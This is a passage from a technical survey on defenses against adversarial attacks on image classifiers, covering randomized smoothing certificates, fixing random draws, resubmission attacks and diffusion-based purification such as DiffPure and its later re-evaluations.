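The vote converges faster when the winning class has a larger lead. Suppose the network classifies the penguin photograph as a king penguin on 60% of all draws and as a chihuahua on 24%, a lead of 0.36. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from its mean, the probability that chihuahua gets at least as many votes as king penguin over n draws is at most exp(−n · 0.36²/2). That is 14% for 30 draws and less than one in a trillion for 500. If the shares were 42% and 40%, chihuahua would win about 30% of 500-draw votes. A defense that votes over hundreds of draws is therefore random only on images where two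 classes are nearly tied. Attacked images are often in this group, because an attack that stops as soon as the label flips leaves the two classes close to a tie.

Gao and colleagues describe a stricter rule, "match all", which returns a label only if all n draws agree and otherwise rejects the image. They don't use it because even unmodified images rarely satisfy it. As n grows, it also converges to a deterministic rule that accepts an image only if practically every possible draw gives the same label.

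G equals the undefended classifier F if F is strictly invariant, and also in Gao and colleagues' one-dimensional Gaussian model after retraining. Otherwise, G and F can differ.

### A weak spot that the vote removes

For example, a classifier on the number line might answer +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, except that it wrongly answers −1 between 2.0 and 2.1. The defense adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and σ = 0.5.

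At the center of the strip, x = 2.05, a draw lands inside the strip only if the noise is smaller than 0.05 in size, a tenth of a standard deviation, which happens about 8% of the time. Draws below zero are negligibly rare here, so about 92% of draws give +1, and the vote returns +1 where F returns −1. The same happens throughout the strip. The boundary at zero moves by only about 0.00002, so G is almost exactly sgn(x), the classifier without the flaw.

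The following comparison of the vote with the original classifier assumes that the inputs come from the two classes of the Gaussian model, centered on −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the attacker may move an input by 0.5.

| Measure | Classifier with the strip | Vote over many draws |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.0% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 56.5% | 69.1% |
| Conditional robust accuracy | 68.0% | 82.2% |

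The vote improves every measure, so there is no tradeoff here. An attacker could previously push any input between 1.5 and 2.6 into the strip, and about a quarter of the +1 class lies in that range. G still agrees with F on 98.8% of ordinary inputs. A defended classifier can be highly invariant and still be much harder to attack if the few inputs on which it differs are the ones the attacker was using.

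The vote removes a strip only if more than half of the draws land outside it, which at σ = 0.5 means the strip must be narrower than about 0.67. The vote also removes narrow regions where the classifier is correct. If inputs between 2.0 and 2.1 did belong to class −1, the defense would mislabel all of them.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses the same vote to guarantee that no small change to an image can alter its label. Earlier researchers had proposed the method and proved looser guarantees for it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible one for Gaussian noise. Their smoothed classifier is the function G for this kind of noise:

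G(x) = the class c that maximizes Pr[F(x + v) = c], where v ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means independent noise of standard deviation σ on every color value. The guarantee covers changes δ whose Euclidean length ‖δ‖ is less than some radius R. In the two-class case, if F gives the winning class on at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, then

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Φ used in the Gaussian model. A share p of a normal distribution lies below the mean plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations.

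The proof looks for the worst network that could have produced the observed share p.

1. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centered on x, and F gives the winning class on a share p of it. Nothing else about F is known.
2. The attacker changes x to x + δ, which moves the whole cloud by δ.
3. Among all classifiers that fit step 1, the one that loses the most votes in this move is the one that places its mistakes where the moved cloud is denser, relative to the old one. These points lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
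4. The move brings the center of the cloud closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖, so the winning class keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the votes.
5. That share exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier that fits step 1 keeps at least as many votes.

With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 when p = 0.9 and 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16 when p = 0.99. The network can withstand a larger change when its answers vary less under noise.

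With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the runner-up's share of the votes. It is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the winner's share and p_B is the runner-up's. For the penguin, with 60% against 24%, the radius is 0.24 at σ = 0.5. The two-class formula gives only 0.13 because it assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival.

The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the method works for networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, because for any longer δ some classifier with the same vote shares changes its answer. But for a particular network, the true distance can be much larger. At the center of the strip in the earlier example, the formula gives a radius of 0.70, while an attacker would have to move the input by 2.05 to change G's answer. The formula uses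 only the 8% share of votes for −1, so its radius has to hold even if all the draws that produce those votes lie on the side the attacker is moving toward.

### Estimating the certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure. The defender classifies n noisy copies, counts the votes for the most frequent class, and computes a lower confidence bound on p. If the bound is above one half, the defender puts it into the formula. Otherwise, the defense abstains. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

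This procedure limits the radius even when every copy gets the same label. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound on p is then 0.99993, and R is at most 3.8σ. With 100 copies, R is at most 1.5σ. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) notes that published work uses between 100 and 100,000 samples, and reports that far fewer than the theory suggests are enough to defeat current query-only attacks. This result was measured on particular attacks, so it doesn't provide a certificate.

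### What smoothing costs and what it covers

The next table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of all images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate that reaches the given radius. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that radius, apart from the small chance of a false certificate. The last column converts the radius into the largest change to each color value, in steps of 1/255, that the certificate covers if the attacker changes all of them.

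| Certified radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Change per color value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 |

The third row is probably a misprint. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.5, the radius can't exceed about 1.9, so the 19% must come from a network with stronger noise, whose clean accuracy would be below 57%.

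An ordinary network of the same design has a clean accuracy of about 76%, so smoothing lowers accuracy by 9 to 32 points. More noise raises the largest possible radius but reduces the number of images the network can still recognize. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) describes the method as a tradeoff between certification and accuracy.

The certificates cover small changes compared with the attacks in earlier sections. A Euclidean change of 1.0 could alter 1,000 color values by 8 steps each. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 may alter all 150,528 color values by 8 steps, a Euclidean change of about 12. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) converts a Euclidean radius into a limit on each color value by dividing it by √d, where d is the number of color values. For ImageNet √d is 388, so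 certifying 8/255 with 100,000 copies would take noise of σ = 3.2 or more, where color values range from 0 to 1.

Small images are easier, because √d is only 55 on CIFAR-10. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) reports 62.6% certified accuracy there for changes of up to 2/255, and 78.8% clean accuracy, using smoothing with TRADES training. It also gives theoretical results suggesting that smoothing might not do much better on large images. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) attributes these limits to current ways of computing certificates, not to smoothing itself. The strip example shows how this could be true, since a certificate that used more than the share p could have come closer to 2.05 than 0.70 does.

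Recent work tries to raise certified accuracy by changing the noise or the training. Hong and colleagues use a small neural network to choose a noise level for each pixel, on the grounds that some pixels matter more than others. They report relative improvements in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% at large radii, where certified accuracy starts low. The certified region reaches further on pixels with more noise, but the largest ordinary ball that fits inside it depends on the pixel with the least noise. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) instead adds a training penalty derived from a bound that covers new images as well as the ones tested.

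### Why the tradeoff argument exempts smoothing

Robustness increases with agreement between draws in Cohen and colleagues' formula, but decreases with invariance in Gao and colleagues' theorem. Gao and colleagues avoid a direct conflict by exempting randomized smoothing, which they say "remains effective in certifying the inherent robustness of a given decision". They don't elaborate much on the exemption, and one of their two main examples of a defense that weakens as invariance rises uses the same Gaussian noise and vote as randomized smoothing.

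Part of the answer is that the Gaussian model uses a linear classifier, which smoothing doesn't change. Cohen and colleagues show that if the base classifier F is linear, the smoothed classifier G is identical to it, and the certified radius is exactly the distance to F's boundary. For example, in one dimension with F(x) = sgn(x) and x > 0, the share of +1 votes is Φ(x/σ), so R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(x/σ)) = x. A straight boundary has no narrow strips for the vote to remove. Neural networks are not linear, so we can't assume that voting returns the undefended classifier for them too.

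The kind of randomness also matters, because Gaussian noise can turn x and x + δ into the same image. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) uses this overlap to explain why a network that does well on noisy copies of the original image must also do well on noisy copies of an altered one. For σ = 0.5 and a change of length 0.5, the two distributions of noisy copies share 62% of their probability mass, so most of the votes are on the same images regardless of how the network behaves.

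Random cropping has no such overlap. Every crop of an altered image contains the attacker's changes to that part, so a network can give the right label on every crop of x and the wrong one on every crop of x + δ. Invariance to noise guarantees some robustness to small pixel changes because the noise includes them, but invariance to crops gives no such guarantee. This fits Sitawarin and colleagues' finding that noise injection preserved more accuracy under attack than any other group of transformations.

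Strict invariance to Gaussian noise is a peculiar case. A network that gave the same label to every noisy copy of x would have an unlimited certified radius, but it would also have to give that label to practically all images, because the noise can in principle turn any image into any other. The general argument against invariant defenses still holds, since the defense would add nothing to such a network, but it would add nothing because the network was already impossible to attack.

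The overlap also shows where smoothing stops providing a theoretical guarantee. An ImageNet attack that uses the full 8/255 budget makes a change of length about 12, and at σ = 0.5 the two clouds barely overlap. Gao and colleagues attacked their ImageNet and ImageNette networks with this budget, so no certificate applied and the Gaussian noise was just another random transformation. On CIFAR-10 the same budget gives a length of 1.74. At σ = 0.5 the certificate reaches this far only if at least 99.975% of the noisy copies get the same label, so most of the accuracy the fine-tuned networks kept in those tests was measured but not guaranteed.

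Fine-tuning on noisy images also removes protection in Gao and colleagues' account, whereas smoothing depends on it for protection. A network that has never seen noise classifies few noisy copies correctly, and a vote can certify the correct label only if that label wins. At σ = 0.5, Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was only 12.3% accurate before fine-tuning, so its certified accuracy could not have been higher than about 12% at any radius.

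Gao and colleagues attribute the robustness of random defenses to errors. This explanation can't apply to certified accuracy, which counts only correct answers out of all images.

### Fixing the draws in advance

If the protection comes from the function G, a defender should be able to draw the noise once, store it and use it for every image. Lucas and colleagues' two versions got about the same number of attacked images right once they used five or so noisy copies. But that is too few copies for either version to be close to G, so the two must often have given different labels to the same image.

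In experiments by Lucas and colleagues, knowing the stored noise gave the attacker essentially no advantage. They point out that this is odd in theory, because an attacker who knows the noise can optimize against exactly those noisy copies instead of having to find a change that works on average. The certificate also fails, because its confidence bound assumes that the noise is independent of the image, and an attacker who knows the noise can choose the image to suit it. They used PGD, as the original smoothing work had done, so a stronger attack might still gain an advantage.

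Lucas and colleagues repeated the comparison on an energy-based defense, which uses one network both to classify images and to score how closely they resemble the training data. The defense adds random noise to an image, then adjusts it in small steps that raise the score, to try to remove the attacker's changes. It can do this to several noisy copies in parallel and combine the results. Only the initial noise is random. The versions with fixed and random noise were almost equally robust with one, two or five copies and at four limits on attack size. The researchers conclude that the adjustment accounts for any robustness the defense has. They also tested a third defense, based on a diffusion model, where the fully fixed version did somewhat worse.

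These comparisons show whether randomness adds anything to a defense, but not whether the defense works. If PGD fails against the energy-based defense because of misleading gradients, it would fail in the same way with fixed noise.

Misleading gradients are easier to detect in a deterministic defense. Lucas and colleagues propose a brute-force test that picks between one and six random directions around an image and tries a grid of points along them. If the grid finds images that fool the network and PGD, searching the same directions, doesn't, the gradients are probably misleading. They tried the test on the discontinuous activation defense, which is already deterministic, and counted an image as vulnerable if any of their methods could make it fool the network. The grid found 95% of the vulnerable images, while PGD found 63% in one run and 91% in 20 runs. On an undefended network, PGD found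 92% in one run and all of them in ten.

The largest grid, with nine points along each of six directions, has about 531,000 points for each image. Testing a defense that votes over 500 new draws at each point would take about 266 million classifications per image, and the results would still be uncertain near ties. Even then, six directions are a tiny part of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so the test can expose a weak defense, but passing it doesn't prove that a defense is strong.

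### Submitting the same image again

When a defense makes new random draws for every prediction, an attacker can also submit the same image repeatedly until the defense misclassifies it. Lucas and colleagues call this the "nag factor", after children who ask for something until their parents give in. The attacker needs only the predicted label each time, not gradients, scores or new images. This approach suits settings where the attacker can easily make many queries without risk and needs only one success.

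Suppose that the defense labels an image correctly with probability p, with independent draws each time. The probability that it does so N times in a row is

p × p × … × p = p^N.

A deterministic defense gives the same answer every time, so for any one image p is 0 or 1, and p^N = p. The table gives p^N for a random defense.

| Probability of a correct label, p | 10 submissions | 100 submissions | 1,000 submissions |
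|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose a deterministic defense draws its noise once and reuses it. An image then gets the correct label on all N of the attacker's submissions with probability p. With a random defense, which draws new noise each time, that probability is p^N. Lucas and colleagues write that p^N can never exceed the deterministic defense's probability of a correct answer. That is true on average over the choice of the fixed noise, but not for every image, because an unlucky fixed draw can mislabel an image that a random defense would usually get right.

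Voting reduces the problem because it pushes p towards 0 or 1. With two classes, if 60% of single draws are correct, a vote over 100 draws is correct about 97% of the time, and a vote over 500 draws is wrong about three times in a million. But if an attacker submits 100 times, the chance that the vote over 100 draws is correct on all of them is only about 6%. Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped them into votes of different sizes. At every size, including the 100 copies used in the original smoothing work, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one as the attacker tried more times.

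An attacker who first alters the image to bring it near a tie would do much better than one who resubmits it unchanged, and the certificate doesn't prevent this. Take an image with p = 0.9 at σ = 0.5, which has a certified radius of 0.64. If the attacker changes it by 0.6, the certificate guarantees that the correct class still has more than half of all possible draws, but in the worst case its share is only 53%. A vote over 500 draws would then be wrong about 8% of the time, and the correct label would have a 44% chance of surviving ten submissions. These errors are possible because the guarantee applies to G, which a deployed defense only approximates.

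Smoothing can reduce this risk by abstaining when the vote is close, but it then answers fewer queries. Fixing the noise would completely stop attacks that rely on resubmitting the same image, but not those that submit many slightly different versions of an image near a tie, since each version may tip the vote the other way.

### How many fixed draws are enough

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a defender can replace new randomness with fixed draws without losing much robustness, provided that there are enough of them. Let A(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the attacker can choose from, and suppose that it is finite. Call an image safe if the random classifier is correct with a probability of more than ½ + η on every version in A(x), for some margin η. The defender takes

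t = (100/η²) · log(|A(x)|/δ)

draws, where |A(x)| is the number of altered versions and δ is a small probability of failure. The defender then fixes these draws and always takes the majority vote over them. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the fixed classifier is wrong on some altered version for at most the share of images that are not safe, plus δ.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a vote over t draws is wrong on a particular altered version of a safe image with probability at most exp(−2tη²). The attacker knows the draws and can pick the worst version, so the proof sums this bound over all |A(x)| versions. Because the bound shrinks exponentially with t, the number of draws only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of versions.

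That logarithm is still large for images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 color values can take up to 17 values, so there are up to 17^3072 altered versions, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 8,700. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 87 million draws. The same argument works with a constant of 1 instead of 100, which reduces the number to about 870,000.

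A defender who takes new draws for every prediction needs far fewer. The attacker must choose an altered version before seeing the draws, so the defender only has to control the error on that version, and about 230 draws are enough for a 1% chance of error with the same margin. In a worst-case proof, the attacker's uncertainty about the draws could reduce the number needed from 870,000 to 230. In Lucas and colleagues' experiments, this uncertainty gave the defender almost no benefit after five draws. Evidently, either neural networks under PGD are much better behaved than the worst case, or PGD is much weaker than the best attack.

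The theorem also requires a finite set of altered versions, so it applies to image files, which store whole numbers, but not if the attacker can feed the network arbitrary decimal values.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove a similar result for certificates. If a random procedure usually estimates the certified radius to within a given margin, the median of t fixed estimates does too, for the same t. Lucas and colleagues state that fixed noise invalidates the certificate, but they fixed a small number of noise patterns and the theorem requires an enormous number, so the two findings are consistent.

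Ahmadi and colleagues tested the idea on a defense that replaces three quarters of the filters in a network's first layer with random ones. The original defense draws new random filters for every prediction. In the derandomized version, 11 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, vote on the label. Both versions used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and the attacks had a budget of 8/255.

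| Test | 11 networks with fixed filters | Vote over 30 new draws |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Single-step gradient attack | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| PGD with 20 steps | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The fixed version was slightly better on every test, but the theorem doesn't explain why. It covers one trained classifier with draws fixed afterwards, whereas here each of the 11 networks was trained with its own filters. That separate training may be enough to make the vote more accurate. The absolute figures also look too high, because both versions got more answers right under AutoAttack than under PGD with 20 steps, and AutoAttack is meant to be the stronger attack.

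## Purifying inputs with a diffusion model

A defender who adds noise to images usually has to retrain the classifier to handle it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. In the same year, Gao and colleagues predicted that this would give no lasting protection, but they lacked the computing power to test it. Later evaluations lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 71% to about 46%, and to between 17% and 24% when the attacker knows the noise.

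### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture emerges. DiffPure starts from an image with only some noise added, and works in three steps:

1. The defense shrinks the input x slightly and adds Gaussian noise v, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · v. The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as a setting called t* rises from 0 to 1, where t* = 1 means pure noise.
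2. A pretrained diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

The random draw θ therefore includes the noise from step 1 and all the fresh noise from step 2.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this adds noise of σ ≈ 0.17 on a 0-to-1 scale, more than five times the attacker's budget of 8/255. At comparable noise levels, Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified fewer than a quarter of images correctly before fine-tuning. DiffPure's classifier had not been trained on noisy images either, yet it classified 89.0% of images correctly, because the denoiser provided the invariance that would otherwise have to come from fine-tuning. The same denoiser can protect any classifier trained on the same kind of images.

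The choice of t* is a compromise, since more noise hides more of both the attacker's change and the picture. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy under attack first rises with t* and then falls. They also prove that noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. But at t* = 0.1, noisy copies of a single attacked image still hardly overlap with noisy copies of the original, because a full-budget attack on CIFAR-10 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, about ten standard deviations of the noise. If the attack disappears, it must therefore do so mostly during denoising.

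In the first evaluation of DiffPure, Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack with 20 draws per step on 512 CIFAR-10 images. DiffPure labelled 70.64% of them correctly, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra training data. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, DiffPure scored 40.93%. It also did better on types of attack that were not used in adversarial training. Under an attack that bends the image instead of changing its colors, DiffPure scored 55.0%, while a network trained against pixel changes scored 4.8%.

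In one test, randomness seemed to matter a great deal. Removing the fresh noise from the denoising steps lowered accuracy under attack from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly.

### What Gao and colleagues predicted

Gao and colleagues saw DiffPure as another case of their Gaussian model. Adding noise lowers invariance and makes the classifier more robust, as the defense does in the model before retraining. Removing the noise restores invariance and eliminates the robustness gained, as retraining does. They concluded that a perfect denoiser would leave no added robustness, because attacking the whole pipeline would be equivalent to attacking the original classifier.

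Testing this was beyond their equipment. An attack on just eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, and a single ImageNet image exceeded the memory. They reviewed DiffPure's published evaluation instead and found two warning signs:

- The attack used only 100 steps and 20 to 30 draws per step, and weaker defenses had needed far more.
- Nie and colleagues did not discuss attacks on the diffusion model itself. An attacker might find an altered image that the diffusion model treats as natural, so that the change survives the denoising and still fools the classifier. Earlier purification defenses had failed in this way.

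The prediction would be true by definition if a perfect denoiser returned exactly the image it received, including the attacker's change, because the defense would then do nothing. But a diffusion model learns to produce images like those in its training set. Given an altered photograph of a penguin, an ideal one would return a penguin without the alteration. The defended classifier would then agree with the undefended one on ordinary photographs and disagree with it on attacked ones, which Gao and colleagues name as a goal for future defenses. The Gaussian model can't represent this case, because an altered input there looks the same as an ordinary one. Experiments therefore have to measure how much of the attacker's change a real denoiser passes on.

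### Attacks with better gradients

A direct attack on DiffPure requires the gradient of the whole process, including every denoising step. The standard way to compute it is to store the intermediate results of each step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process and needs only a fixed amount of memory. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

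*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker can compute its gradient directly. This gradient only approximates that of the real defense, but it worked much better than the adjoint method. Lee and Kim's PGD attack ran for 200 steps with 20 draws per step, or 4,000 gradients per image, on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy under five combinations of attack and gradient. The third row is Nie and colleagues' original result, and the others are Lee and Kim's.

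| Attack | Gradient of the purification | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | replaced by a simple approximation | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | adjoint method | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack | surrogate process | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | surrogate process | 46.84% |

Changing only the gradient lowered DiffPure's accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points. The evaluation was therefore too weak, as the first warning sign suggested, but the number of draws wasn't the main reason, since Lee and Kim also used 20. AutoAttack was less effective than PGD here, as it had been against the tuned mixture of transformations.

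*ADBM* (2024), which proposes a competing purifier, avoids the approximation by computing the full gradient, recalculating intermediate results when needed instead of storing them. It reports 45.83% robust accuracy for DiffPure, almost the same as Lee and Kim's figure, and 41.21% for a version whose denoising adds no fresh noise. Removing that noise therefore lowered robust accuracy by fewer than five points under this stronger attack, compared with 31 points under the original one, so most of the apparent benefit of random denoising came from interfering with the original attack.

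Part of the difficulty is that gradients can vanish or explode over so many steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) addresses this by adding a second objective at intermediate denoising steps, which pushes the reconstruction away from its normal course. It reports that this attack is more effective than earlier ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Under these attacks, DiffPure lost its lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In Lee and Kim's tests, an adversarially trained network of the same design scored 66.01% under PGD, 19 points more than DiffPure. They also found that purification makes adversarially trained networks less robust, contrary to what Nie and colleagues had reported. The strongest such network they tried scored 69.03% on its own and 58.24% behind the purifier, and more noise lowered the score further, to 52.97%.

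The case against DiffPure is weaker on ImageNet. Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 38.71% with a budget of 4/255, about two points below the original figure. The best adversarially trained network in their comparison reached 39.11% but was much less accurate on unmodified images. Their ImageNet attack had 20 steps instead of 200, however, so a longer attack might lower DiffPure's figure considerably.

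### Staying close to the input

Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, a related purifier that keeps the purified image similar to the input by steering each denoising step towards it. Its designers expected this guidance to preserve the image's content. The guidance can measure similarity by pixel-by-pixel distance or by structural similarity (SSIM).

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under PGD with the surrogate |
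|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Pixel distance | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance provides the clearest evidence for Gao and colleagues' tradeoff in any purification defense. It makes the defended classifier behave more like the undefended one, which raises clean accuracy by six points and lowers accuracy under attack by almost 32. Guidance brings back the attacker's change because it pulls the purified image toward the attacked one. Unlike the tradeoff in the Gaussian model at ε = 1, this one doesn't depend on the conditional measure, because the number of correct answers under attack falls. The tradeoff is almost invisible under the weaker BPDA attack.

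A vote over many purifications has a milder effect. With more noise, at t* = 0.2, Lee and Kim found that combining 40 runs raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points and left accuracy under attack about the same. Conditional robust accuracy must therefore have fallen, but the only drawback of voting for the defender was the extra computing time.

### Fixing the noise

Lucas and colleagues included DiffPure among the defenses they derandomized. They used its published code on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with AutoAttack's version of PGD. The defense scored 67% under attack when it used the same initial noise for every image and 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns. The random original scored 88%, and using three patterns matched that result. They concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising, not the randomness.

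There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. First, the 88% is about as high as DiffPure's accuracy with no attack, 89.0% at t* = 0.1, and an attack that barely affects the random version is a poor way to measure how much randomness contributes. Second, Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but Nie and colleagues' denoising steps also add noise. If that noise stayed random in the experiment, the version with one noise pattern was only partly deterministic.

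Knowing part of the noise helps an attacker much less than knowing all of it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests an attacker who knows the exact random values the defense will use. A purifier with random denoising lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew both the initial noise and the denoising noise. A purifier with deterministic denoising has only the initial noise, and it lost most of its robustness when the attacker knew that noise. Yuezhang and Wei, who had independently proposed the same kind of test, report that accuracy under attack was 16.8% when the attacker knew all the noise.

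### Splitting the measured robustness in two

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, write the accuracy that an evaluator measures as a sum:

measured accuracy under attack = accuracy with fixed noise + residue due to randomness.

The first term is measured by fixing every random value used to add and remove noise, and using the same values in the attack and the test. This makes the purifier deterministic, so the attacker optimizes against the exact function that will label the image. The second term, the residue, is whatever remains. The equation is true by definition, so its usefulness depends on whether the two terms have separate causes.

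The table gives their results, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The basic attack is PGD on CIFAR-10 and BPDA on ImageNet.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, random noise | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Random noise, basic attack | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Random noise, basic attack with EOT | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Fixed noise, basic attack | 23.7% | 29.5% |

On CIFAR-10, fixing the noise lowers the measured robustness of 71.9% by 48 points, leaving only a third of it. Lucas and colleagues' figures had suggested that about three quarters would remain. The ImageNet figure is probably too high, because BPDA was the weakest attack in Lee and Kim's comparison.

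On CIFAR-10, the residue is 48 points under plain PGD and 36 under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim's attack reduced a similar defense's accuracy to 46.84%, which would make the residue about 23 points. Better attacks on the random defense shrink the residue while the defense stays the same, so some of it comes from weak evaluation.

Yuezhang and Wei attribute all of it to gradient masking, meaning that the randomness makes a weakness harder for the attack to find without removing it. They argue that EOT can't fix this because it behaves like a transfer attack. It prepares a change that works on average across draws, while the defense labels the image with one particular draw. Changing the purifier's noise altered its output about 170 times as much as changing the image within the attacker's range. The best attacks for two different draws had a correlation of 0.08, where 1 means the same direction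 and 0 means unrelated directions. An EOT attack had a correlation of 0.17 with the best attack for the draw used in the test.

To explain why this protects the classifier, they model the harmful changes to an image as a cap on a sphere. The center of the cap is the best attack for the current draw, and a change of a given length fools the classifier if it points close enough to that center. In their experiments, attacks with a higher correlation left a smaller residue. But all the attacks on random noise had correlations of at most about 0.2, so the results are weak evidence of what a much better attack would achieve.

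Averaging can't close the gap by itself. If the attacks for any two draws had a correlation of 0.08, the average of many such attacks would have a correlation of at most √0.08, or about 0.28, with the attack for a new draw. This calculation simplifies EOT, and an attacker might find a change that works on most draws without being the best for any of them. Still, it suggests that some of the remaining robustness is real in one sense, because a white-box attacker doesn't know the next draw. The fixed-noise figure of 23.7% describes a defense without randomness, or an attacker who can predict the draws, and is too pessimistic for a random defense that faces a single attempt.

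This answers a question the one-dimensional model left open. In that model, the best attack is the same for every draw, so randomness can protect only by causing errors. On images, the best attack varies so much between draws that not knowing the next draw makes an attacker less effective.

### Resubmission and selective attacks

Like any defense that makes new random draws for every prediction, DiffPure is weaker against an attacker who can resubmit the same image. An altered image that fools it on 20% of draws has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten submissions. Evaluations that test each attacked image once don't measure this weakness.

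Two papers center their criticism on evaluations that test each image only once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that this understates the risk of resubmission. They also criticize EOT because, when different draws are vulnerable to different changes, averaging their gradients produces a compromise that may work on none of them. Their attack concentrates on the draws where the image is already vulnerable, which suits an attacker who can resubmit and needs the defense to fail on only one draw.

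*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes the apparent robustness of purification to inaccurate gradients and to testing each input only once, and reports that the defense collapses when an evaluation corrects both. It also proves that gradient-based attacks on the whole pipeline effectively target the diffusion model instead of the classifier, making it output images that the classifier gets wrong. This is close to the second warning sign that Gao and colleagues raised, although they thought of it as a separate attack that DiffPure's evaluation had missed.

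*TARO* (2026) tests purifiers against *DiffBreak*'s strongest kind of attack, which makes smooth, large-scale changes and limits them by a measure of how similar two images look to people. DiffPure with a newer diffusion model scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10, and so did a purifier that removes the noise in one step. The attack ran three times on 64 images, with 100 steps and 20 draws per step. These results aren't comparable with the figures above because the attacker did not have to keep every color value within 8/255 of the original. *TARO* reports that its own purifier remained substantially more robust, but that is the defense the paper is promoting.

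### What survives when the noise is fixed

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies almost no images correctly under a strong attack with a budget of 8/255. In Yuezhang and Wei's test, a network with purified inputs still classified 23.7% correctly when the noise was fixed, so randomness can't explain that part of its robustness.

Purification moves attacked images further from their originals instead of restoring them. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance between attacked images and their originals was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after. The direction of the move depends mostly on the noise, but with the noise fixed, the original and all its altered versions move to nearly the same place. Yuezhang and Wei measured how far a set of slightly altered versions of an image spread around their center. The typical distance from the center shrank from 1.00 to 0.24 with fixed noise and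 grew to 3.28 when the noise varied.

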